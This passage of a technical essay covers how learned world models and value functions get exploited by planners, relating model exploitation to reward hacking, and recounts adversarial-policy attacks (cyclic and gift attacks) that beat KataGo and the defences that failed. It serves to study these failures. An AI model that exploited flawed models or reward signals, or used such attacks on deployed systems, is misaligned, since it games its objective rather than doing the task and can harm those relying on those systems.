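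The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way everywhere in some region. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues prove that all policies then rank in the same order in the model as in reality, even outside the region. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. A relationship between such functions that holds in a small region holds everywhere.

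Under the theorem, the model is exploitable whenever three conditions hold. The set of policies must contain an open subset, which means that some policy's action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly and independently without leaving the set. Both value functions must be non-trivial, so that neither gives every policy the same value. They must also be non-equivalent, which means that they don't order all the policies identically.

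The first condition matters even in a small problem. Suppose the robot can also take the stairs, so that the true penalties are 6 for the corridor, 8 for the stairs and 20 for the wet floor. A model with a slip probability of 0.3 gives penalties of 6, 8 and 10, which ranks the three options correctly. But if the robot can also choose at random, it could take the corridor 60% of the time and the wet floor 40%. The model gives this policy a penalty of 7.6, which is better than the stairs, but its true penalty is 11.6, which is worse.

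Such reversals can affect policies that a sensible planner would consider, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, and the set of all policies that are nearly deterministic. The first extension is less alarming if "best" means best in reality, because two policies that are both nearly optimal can't differ much in value. But a planner can only select policies that are nearly optimal according to its model, and their real values may differ greatly.

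### What a wrong model shares with a wrong reward

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose a faulty model favours one policy over another. We can define a new reward for each action in each state, equal to how often the favoured policy takes that action there in the real environment minus how often the other policy does. Under this reward, the favoured policy also scores higher in the real environment.

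This is a precise version of the critics' charge that explicit planning only moves the failure. Someone who sees only the planner's choice between those two policies cannot tell whether it has the right reward and a wrong model or a wrong reward and the right model. But the construction handles one pair of policies at a time, so it does not show that a single wrong reward would explain everything the planner does.

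The reverse doesn't hold, because two rewards can be hackable as a pair even when the world model can't be exploited. For example, an agent's reward might depend only on which of two buttons it presses. A reward for pressing the first button and a reward for pressing the second are then hackable as a pair, but the world model's predictions about the next state don't affect the score.

Reward functions and world models also differ when the set of policies is finite. A program that always makes the same move in the same position of a finite game chooses from such a set, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set, every reward function has a useful proxy that differs from it harmlessly, for instance by ranking two policies equally when the true reward ranks them differently. (The later paper adds a minor condition that their proof needed.) World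 models have no such guarantee, as a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies shows. One policy earns a reward at every step, one some of the time, and one never. Every world model ranks these three policies in the same order, so no model can differ from reality harmlessly.

But no model can differ harmfully there either, so the missing guarantee is weak evidence of danger. Other problems do allow harmless differences. If the robot must pick one of its three routes outright, a model with a slip probability of 0.2 gives the stairs and the wet floor the same penalty of 8. The model misses the difference between those two routes, but it doesn't rank any route above a better one. Nobody has yet found a general condition that separates the safe finite cases from the unsafe ones.

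### The safe horizon

Because tiny reversals are rarely a safety problem, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues also define exploitation with a margin. A model is ε-exploitable if it and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε. Let δ be the model's error for the worst combination of state and action, measured as the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε exists as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

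$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times further requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

Over *h* steps, the chance of a prediction error is roughly *h*δ, and an error can affect up to *h* steps of later reward. The possible error in a policy's value therefore grows roughly with *h*²δ, which is why the square root appears. A reversal involves errors in the values of two policies. If neither error exceeds ε, the model can't rank one policy higher by more than ε when the other is actually better by more than ε.

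The hundredfold figure also assumes that ε stays at 1 while the largest possible return grows with the horizon. A designer who plans ten times further may accept a loss ten times larger. The last column of the table applies the same bound but sets the acceptable loss to a tenth of the largest possible return.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerated loss of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerated loss of 10% of the maximum |
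|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

With a proportional tolerance, planning ten times further takes a model only about ten times more accurate.

No formula based on δ alone can give a tighter bound, because some pairs of models reach this one exactly. Most pairs probably stay below it. In a small example with three states and an effective horizon of 10, the researchers compared pairs of models on policies that differ in a single probability. One pair had an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The size of a model's error is a poor guide to the harm it does, since another pair had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35.

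The formula is also hard to apply to the robot planners in the previous section. Since δ is the worst error over all states and actions, a low average error on held-out data doesn't bound it. If a model predicts a single next state, a prediction that is off by a millimetre counts as entirely wrong, which makes δ equal to 1 and shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + ε. The theorem and the formula are also proved only for finite numbers of states and actions, whereas those robots have continuous positions and movements.

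The theorem rules out a promise of perfect safety, but it does not show that a given planner will find a reversal, or that the loss will be large if it does. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, where hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner that swings up a two-jointed pendulum and found only small differences. They were probably small because the planner uses a short horizon and replans at every step.

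### Planning less

The simplest response to an inaccurate model is to plan less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions each. The true discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. They estimated a model from 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour, planned in it with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well the plans did in the true problem. Plans were worst at the lowest and highest discount factors and best in between. The best horizon grew with more data, but the best discount factor stayed below about 0.65 on average, or a horizon of less than three steps.

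Their explanation is overfitting, or fitting the noise in a small sample. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies. If the planner counts only immediate rewards, the model's predictions don't matter and a single policy is optimal. As the discount factor approaches 1, at least 256 policies can be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. A shorter horizon leaves fewer ways for errors in the model to change the plan.

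The same happens when the model is exact but the search samples only a small share of possible futures. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, Jiang and colleagues found that tree search earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and that the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulated futures from 5,000 to 100,000.

The safe-horizon formula also supports a shorter horizon, but shortening it reduces the planner's foresight. The random problems probably favour short horizons because the effects of an action soon fade in them. A robot that must first walk away from its goal to reach a door would never get to the goal by looking only three steps ahead. A value function at the horizon restores some foresight, but the formula doesn't cover errors in the value function. A shorter horizon may sometimes lose little. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in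 which longer predicted sequences brought diminishing gains in learning values even when the dynamics were exact.

Choosing the right horizon is a separate problem because nobody knows δ in advance. Jiang and colleagues had some success with cross-validation, planning in a model built from part of the data and scoring the plan in a model built from the rest. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead presents a method that learns how large the model's accumulated error is around each state and sets the horizon there accordingly, so that one badly modelled region doesn't shorten every plan.

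A planner can also keep its horizon and choose from fewer policies. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) tried this on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently. They trained a world model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then trained policy networks of different sizes inside it. Larger networks kept doing better in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the real game. The paper's analysis is that each added policy may be better than those already available, but the model may also badly overestimate its value. Recent robot planners restrict the search more directly. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a two-level version of LeWorldModel that keeps the search close to its training data, because the high-level search had exploited the predictor.

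The theorem still applies under each of these restrictions unless the restriction rules out all small independent adjustments. The restrictions help by making harmful reversals rarer, but they may exclude the best plan.

### Avoiding uncertain predictions

Another approach lets the planner plan far ahead but discourages it from relying on doubtful predictions. Engineers often detect these with an ensemble, a group of world models trained separately on the same data. The models' predictions tend to differ more where the data is scarce, so the size of the difference is a rough measure of uncertainty.

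Two methods from 2020 use such a measure for agents that must learn from a fixed set of recordings. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here *u* is the estimated uncertainty about action *a* in state *s*, and λ determines how much it counts. *MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff. If a predicted path enters a region the method classifies as unknown, the path ends in an artificial state called HALT, with a large negative reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the usual test for an unknown region is whether the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops predicted paths in uncertain regions, but without the large penalty.

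Suppose the robot's model puts the slip probability at 0.05 because its data contained few wet floors. The wet floor then has a predicted penalty of 5. An uncertainty penalty of 2 raises this to 7, and the robot correctly takes the corridor. But it would apply the same penalty to an unfamiliar dry shortcut that was safe. MOPO guarantees only that, if the uncertainty estimate is valid, the learned policy will do about as well as the best policy that stays where uncertainty is small. That policy may be much worse than the best policy overall.

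The model is still imperfect after the penalty, so the theorem still applies. But the penalty changes where the reversals are, because the planner now gives low scores to many of the policies that the model would have overrated. This works only if estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. Models trained on the same data can learn the same mistake, and then they agree even though they are all wrong. That may be why penalizing disagreement helped the Wall planner much less than correcting its data did.

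Robust planning also assumes that the model may be wrong, but it considers a range of possible models and picks the plan with the best worst case. If the slip probability could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.8, the robot assigns the wet floor a penalty of 20 and takes the corridor. As long as the true dynamics lie within the range, the plan will do at least as well as its worst-case score, even if the ranking of other plans is wrong. The theorem does not forbid this guarantee. The range is hard to choose, though, because a narrow one may exclude the true dynamics and a wide one can make every useful action look too dangerous.

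Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, deal with a more specific error, in which a planner aims for a state it can't reach. In their grid game, an agent has to find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either item. A network proposes intermediate targets. About 3% of its proposals were impossible states, and about 5% were possible but out of reach, such as a state without the sword after the agent had picked it up.

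A second network estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach each target, so that the planner can reject targets the agent will probably never reach. The agent's own successes contain no unreachable targets, so a quarter of the training examples used targets that the proposing network had invented, and another quarter used states from other episodes. After training on 50 layouts, the agent chose fewer unreachable targets and succeeded more often on new layouts than the same agent without the second network. The check doesn't help when the agent can reach a target but the planner has misjudged its value or risk.

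### Repairing the model

Engineers can also try to correct the model where planners exploit it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose world model predicted that a cube would attach to the gripper even when the grasp missed. Like Parthasarathy and colleagues, the researchers trained the model further on the planner's failures, then retrained the planner too. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another latent model, PLDM. The researchers say they can't yet tell when exploitation will return. The theorem gives a reason for caution, since the repaired model is still imperfect.

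Collecting real failures can be expensive or dangerous. Three of the researchers behind the exploitation theorem, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to correct the model with human judgments instead. A person looks at two imagined sequences and says which is more physically realistic. Training then adjusts the world model so that it gives the preferred sequence a higher probability. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to sequence σ, the training method treats the chance that a person prefers σ⁰ to σ¹ as

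$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

It matters that people judge whether a path is realistic rather than whether it succeeds. In a maze, a path through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so someone asked which path is better might choose it and reinforce the model's error.

Learning a model from such judgments alone is very inefficient. It took about a million of them to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and collects judgments mostly on situations where an ensemble of three models disagrees. In one experiment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of mazes on 500 transitions each and then corrected them with 1,600 judgments. The table gives the percentage of transitions the models predicted correctly.

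| Maze size | Before correction | Questions chosen evenly | Questions chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved a trained model, while choosing questions evenly made it worse. RENEW's advantage did not carry over reliably to continuous movement. On two simple control tasks, choosing questions evenly gave lower errors than RENEW at the setting that worked best for both methods.

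A program with access to the true dynamics made all the judgments in these experiments, so the results don't show how well people would do. The experiments also measured prediction errors and uncertainty, not whether a planner performed better in the corrected model. This matters because, under the safe-horizon formula, the guarantee barely improves until the last large error is gone. These mazes are deterministic, so one confident wrong prediction anywhere brings δ close to 1, and for ε = 1 the guaranteed horizon stays at about two steps whether the model is 88% or 97% accurate. A planner may still benefit from the correction because it has fewer errors to find.

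People would also have to notice the errors. RENEW is meant for obvious violations, such as an object passing through a wall, but most of the bad plans that Tian and colleagues found in Cube ended in predicted states that looked ordinary. People would have a better chance of spotting the errors if they saw each predicted step with the action that supposedly caused it, because the round-trip check relies on that same comparison.

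## Go programs with exact rules and a learned evaluation

The planners in the previous two sections went wrong largely because their learned world models were inaccurate. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, looks ahead using the exact rules of Go instead of a learned model. Its objective is to win under those rules, and programmers wrote its search by hand. Training produces only the value function and the policy prior, so when KataGo blunders, the fault must lie in one of these two or in a search too short to correct their errors.

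In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, like AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself. A single neural network trains on these games and has two main outputs, called heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and training pushes these probabilities toward the moves the tree search preferred. The value head estimates the chance of winning from a position, and training pushes this estimate toward the result of the game. For most of a game, the search can't reach the end, so KataGo chooses moves using the value head's predictions rather than actual wins and losses.

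### How the search divides its attention

KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and researchers measure its effort in visits, the number of times the search passes through a position. At each position on the way down the tree, the search follows the move *m* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(m)=\bar V(m)+c\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(m)}$$

Here V̄(*m*) is the average value of the positions examined after the move, as seen by the player whose turn it is. *P*(*m*) is the move's prior probability, *N* is the total number of visits to the position, *n*(*m*) is the number that went to this move, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. It grows slowly as *N* rises, and it shrinks with each visit to the move.

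Suppose KataGo is evaluating a move that looks winning, but the opponent has a reply that refutes it. Suppose the policy head gives this reply a prior of only 0.001, and *c* is 1.25. Until the search tries the reply, its bonus is 0.00125 × √*N*. After 4,096 visits to the position, the bonus is 0.08, and after ten million visits it is about 4.

If values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, a bonus of 4 outweighs any difference in value, so the search will try the reply. A bonus of 0.08 may not be enough. KataGo initially rates an untried move at the average value of the position before the move, minus a deduction. If the deduction were 0.2, the search would first try the reply after about 25,600 visits.

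Trying the refutation once does little to make the search explore it further, because its exploration bonus then falls. If its estimated value stays 0.2 below that of the favourite move, it gets only about 20 of the ten million visits. It gets more only if the value head rates the positions that follow it highly enough.

### A weakness that one written rule removed

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary has a much smaller network and starts from random weights. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When its tree search reaches KataGo's turn, it uses the KataGo network to predict the reply. The researchers let it run that network on any position but not read its weights.

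The adversary first played against old, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. Once it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner and left a few weak stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo could have captured those stones, but it passed instead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. KataGo lost because the rules it had trained on gave it no points for territory that still contained enemy stones.

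In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, the value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network also predicted an average lead of 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86 points.

A little search largely fixed this weakness. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, its win rate fell from 88% against KataGo with 8 visits per move to 8% against KataGo with 16. Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness completely by letting KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that the opponent can never take. Ordinary code can check this condition. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

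The rule makes KataGo keep playing in games that are already decided, even in positions where passing is best because whoever plays first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up those positions and beat the version with the rule, though it lost to the version without it.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary learned what they call the cyclic attack. It places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the encirclement took more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few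 months might have found.

This adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. In 50 games at each higher setting, it won 82% against one million visits and 72% against ten million. The researchers estimate that KataGo needs only a few hundred visits per move to be stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

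The attack also works on other programs. The adversary was not trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, both stronger than the best humans, and its search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. It still won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who had studied the attack did much better. The team's Go expert, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

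But the adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 public games it had a beginner's rating. Its wins over KataGo, which beats professionals, therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo and not from greater skill.

### Why ten million visits are not enough

The adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched with ten million visits. A search that long should have prevented the losses if, as the worked example suggests, they happen because the policy head neglects the refutation and a short search never tries it. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, each showing its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five. At a billion visits, even a reply with a prior of 0.001 would have a bonus of about 40,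 so the search would certainly have tried it.

The value head's errors complete the explanation of these losses. In games that KataGo loses this way, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before the capture, often just one move before. When the search tries the refutation, the value head therefore still rates the position as excellent for KataGo, and the search soon turns to other moves. To correct the estimate, the search would have to follow the line all the way to the capture, where the exact rules remove the stones from the board.

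The adversary learned to make that line longer. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.4 in games against KataGo with little search and 8.4 in games against KataGo with ten million visits. Since the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move, looking two moves further ahead can require much more search.

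More search still helps. In ten positions from games it lost to an earlier version of the adversary, KataGo chose a wrong move every time with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits.

The researchers also found signs of the error inside the network. When they changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, even though the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. A few groups of units in the 26th layer responded strongly to the change, and later training on cyclic positions altered the same units. The misjudgment therefore appears in that layer, though it may originate in an earlier one.

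### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

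In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions that had trained longer on such positions. Training the old adversary further raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the compute that the defence had used. Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another adversary, using a larger, more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

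Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack" that involves no ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a place where KataGo would then have to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that recapture, which lets the adversary revive a dead group. KataGo's search applies this rule exactly, and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids, but KataGo still blunders because the network misjudges the rule's consequences.

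For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games against it at 65,536 visits. The training also seems to have made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, since the original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

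Tseng and colleagues' third defence was a different type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large ring. They trained a program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant points directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary trained further against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. They suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

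The table gives the main results. The last column compares the adversary's total training compute with that of the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
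| Added positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | new cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | new cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

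The transformer result is weaker evidence than the others that an attack takes little compute, because that program had little training and its attacker had already trained extensively against KataGo. All three defences made attacks harder, but they failed because each protected well against known attacks and poorly against new variants, many of which look nearly the same to a human. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues think that ways of generating attacks with less compute might eventually produce a robust program.

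### The weakness in 2026

Reports from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. In August 2026, a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, covered a livestream by Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017. Ke said that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones. His remark is not a controlled test, but it matches the result Wang and colleagues reported.

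AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo's new transformer network gives significantly stronger analysis and misreads fewer complicated fights. The notice does not include results against cyclic attacks. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues is a reason not to assume that a transformer alone removes the weakness, although their network was probably much weaker than KataGo's.

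A match in July 2026 shows how much KataGo's weakness against the cyclic attack differs from being a weak player in general. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game, Shin protected his lead with a large, well-studied opening pattern that left less of the board open, and with precise play at the end. The best human player needed a two-stone head start to win by normal means, whereas Wang's colleague had used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo program after giving it nine stones.

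### A gap in skill or a substitute for winning

These failures can be seen as a gap in competence. KataGo selects moves to win, but it can't judge whether a ring of stones is safe, much as a strong chess player might misjudge an unusual endgame. The effect of search supports this interpretation. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily as KataGo searched more, and the win rate of one later cyclic attack fell from 81% to 4% between 512 and 4,096 visits. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on defences, describes both the gift attack and that cyclic attack as traps that close just beyond what the network can foresee.

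On the robot planners' Wall task, by contrast, longer searches made plans worse because they found more of the world model's errors. KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so when a longer search reaches a capture or the end of the game, the actual result replaces the learned estimate. An exact simulator therefore lets search correct the learned parts, though this may take far more visits than is practical.

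Critics of explicit planners can attribute the same failures to what the search maximizes. KataGo's stated objective is to win, but its search mostly maximizes the output of the value head, a learned substitute for winning. The adversary finds positions where this output is high but the true chance of winning is low. KataGo then skillfully steers toward them, building the ring itself and ignoring simple moves that would save it. This resembles reward hacking, except that the opponent benefits from the faulty score instead of KataGo. The exact objective in the code does not protect KataGo until the search gets close enough to the end of the game to use it.

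The evidence fits a gap in KataGo's competence better than it fits a different goal. The CoinRun agent's behavior on new levels can be predicted from its goal of going right, but no known goal explains KataGo's losses in a comparable way. Saying that KataGo pursues high value estimates only restates that its value head is wrong. KataGo's estimate also falls once the capture is close, whereas the CoinRun agent kept running past the coin.

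Despite this distinction, the critics' point still holds for the safety of a planner. The program had a correct, readable objective but still confidently chose losing moves, because it relied on a learned estimate to choose them. Having separate parts did make the fault easier to locate. Since the rules and the objective were known to be correct, the researchers could compare the value head's estimates with the actual results and test how much search was needed to correct them. But this has not led to a lasting repair. The passing rule worked because code can determine exactly when a pass is safe, and nobody has written a comparable rule for rings.

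How worrying this is depends partly on how many such faults there are. A comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities. KataGo's concepts may be nearly right, with one or two errors that further training could remove, or they may contain so many errors that a new attack can always find another. The later experiments fall between the two. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found are cyclic, which suggests one badly learned concept rather than many unrelated ones. But that concept has many variants, and training KataGo on some of them has not fixed its play against the rest.

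### When no opponent is looking for the gap

Rings of this kind are very rare in normal games, and people had used KataGo for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited them. Suppose one game in 100,000 would produce a misjudged ring by chance. Against opponents who don't seek such positions, KataGo would lose at most one game in 100,000 to this fault, and ordinary testing would measure its reliability fairly well. The adversary produced the rare position in almost every game, so its win rate of more than 95% is weak evidence of how often KataGo blunders against anyone else.

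This supports the case for explicit planners where the environment is mostly not adversarial, as in a kitchen or a warehouse. But even there, the planner's search tends to select plans that its value function overrates. In Go, the search limits this effect by choosing the opponent's best replies, which lower the value of overrated plans. It misses the cyclic trap only because the simulated opponent relies on the same value head. A robot planning alone in a kitchen has no simulated opponent, so nothing in its search lowers the value of an overrated plan.

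Some planners will also face real opponents. Wang and colleagues mention that similar failures could be disastrous in automated trading and self-driving cars, and at least in trading, other people can profit from a program's mistakes. Their attack needed only a copy of the program to practise against. A human expert needed even less, and could learn the method from recorded games and use it against programs that the adversary had not trained against.

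## MuZero, which learns its model from rewards and values

KataGo's search can correct its value head because the search follows the exact rules of Go. DeepMind's MuZero searches in much the same way, but it isn't given the rules and learns its own model of the game while it learns to play. The only training signals for this model are rewards, game results and the search's own choices. The goal therefore shaped what the model learned, which makes MuZero a harder case for the claim that the goal is a separate part of the system.

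### Three learned functions

A representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a latent state. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy prior and a value estimate, like KataGo's two heads. The search is AlphaZero's hand-written tree search, except that it also adds up predicted rewards along each path.

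Schrittwieser and colleagues list three places where AlphaZero's search uses the rules: to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves, and to stop when the game is over. MuZero replaces all three with learned predictions. It is still given the legal moves in the current position, but deeper in the search it can consider an illegal move or continue past the end of the game.

Training starts from a stretch of recorded play. The program encodes the observation at time *t*, then runs the dynamics function for *K* = 5 steps using the actions the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

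$$\ell_t=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\hat r^{\,k}_t)+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},\hat v^{\,k}_t)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\hat p^{\,k}_t)\Bigr]$$

The predicted reward *r̂* should match the reward *u* the agent received. The predicted value *v̂* should match *z*, which in board games is the final result. In Atari games, *z* is the discounted sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. The prior *p̂* should match π, the share of visits the search gave to each action. A further term keeps the network's weights small. All three functions are trained together on this loss.

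As in KataGo, the prior learns from the search. If the prior gives an action a probability of 0.2, but the search looks ahead and gives it 60% of the visits, training pushes the prior toward 0.6. The next search then starts from a better guess and can improve on it again.

No term in MuZero's loss compares a latent state with anything in the world. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the loss with the same three terms in 2026.

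### What the loss lets the model ignore

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe formally what such a model has to get right. Take any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the Bellman update of *v* is

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\bigl[\,r+\gamma\,v(s')\,\bigr]$$

where the agent chooses an action in state *s* by following π, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it produces the correct update for every policy and function in the set. Larger sets leave fewer such models. If the set contains every policy and every function, only the true model is left.

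Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each parcel it carries across a room with a vase in it. The vase doesn't affect the reward, and its pieces wouldn't slow the robot down if it broke. The value of any policy then depends on where the robot and the parcel are, not on the vase.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proper Value Equivalence* that a model required only to give each policy its correct value may assign arbitrary dynamics to any part of the state that never affects any value. So the vase might break or mend by itself in the model. A latent state could also leave the vase out, representing the room with a whole vase and the room with a broken one by the same list of numbers. None of this harms the robot's deliveries, because the best policy in any model that values all policies correctly is also the best policy in reality.

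That guarantee applies only to the reward used in training. Suppose the owner later adds a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase. The planner has to compute the penalty from a predicted latent state, and if the two rooms share one latent state, any formula will give both the same penalty. A camera could confirm that the vase has broken, but the planner couldn't predict which route would break it. A longer search wouldn't help, and neither would more training on the old reward, since the model already predicts the old values correctly.

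Under the 2020 definition, a designer who thinks of the vase before training can require the model to keep track of it. The designer does this by including in the set of functions one that equals 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken.

This argument concerns what the loss permits, and trained networks may behave better than the loss requires. The encoder receives the whole image, and no term in the loss requires it to discard the vase. Rewards may also depend on more than they seem to. If broken pieces slowed the robot down, its values would depend on them, and an accurate model would have to represent them.

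### What trained models keep

In small experiments, Grimm and colleagues trained models of a grid of four rooms to give policies their correct values. In one model, the agent's path contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, but the values were still right because the errors balanced out. That model was a table of probabilities, though, not a network that encodes images.

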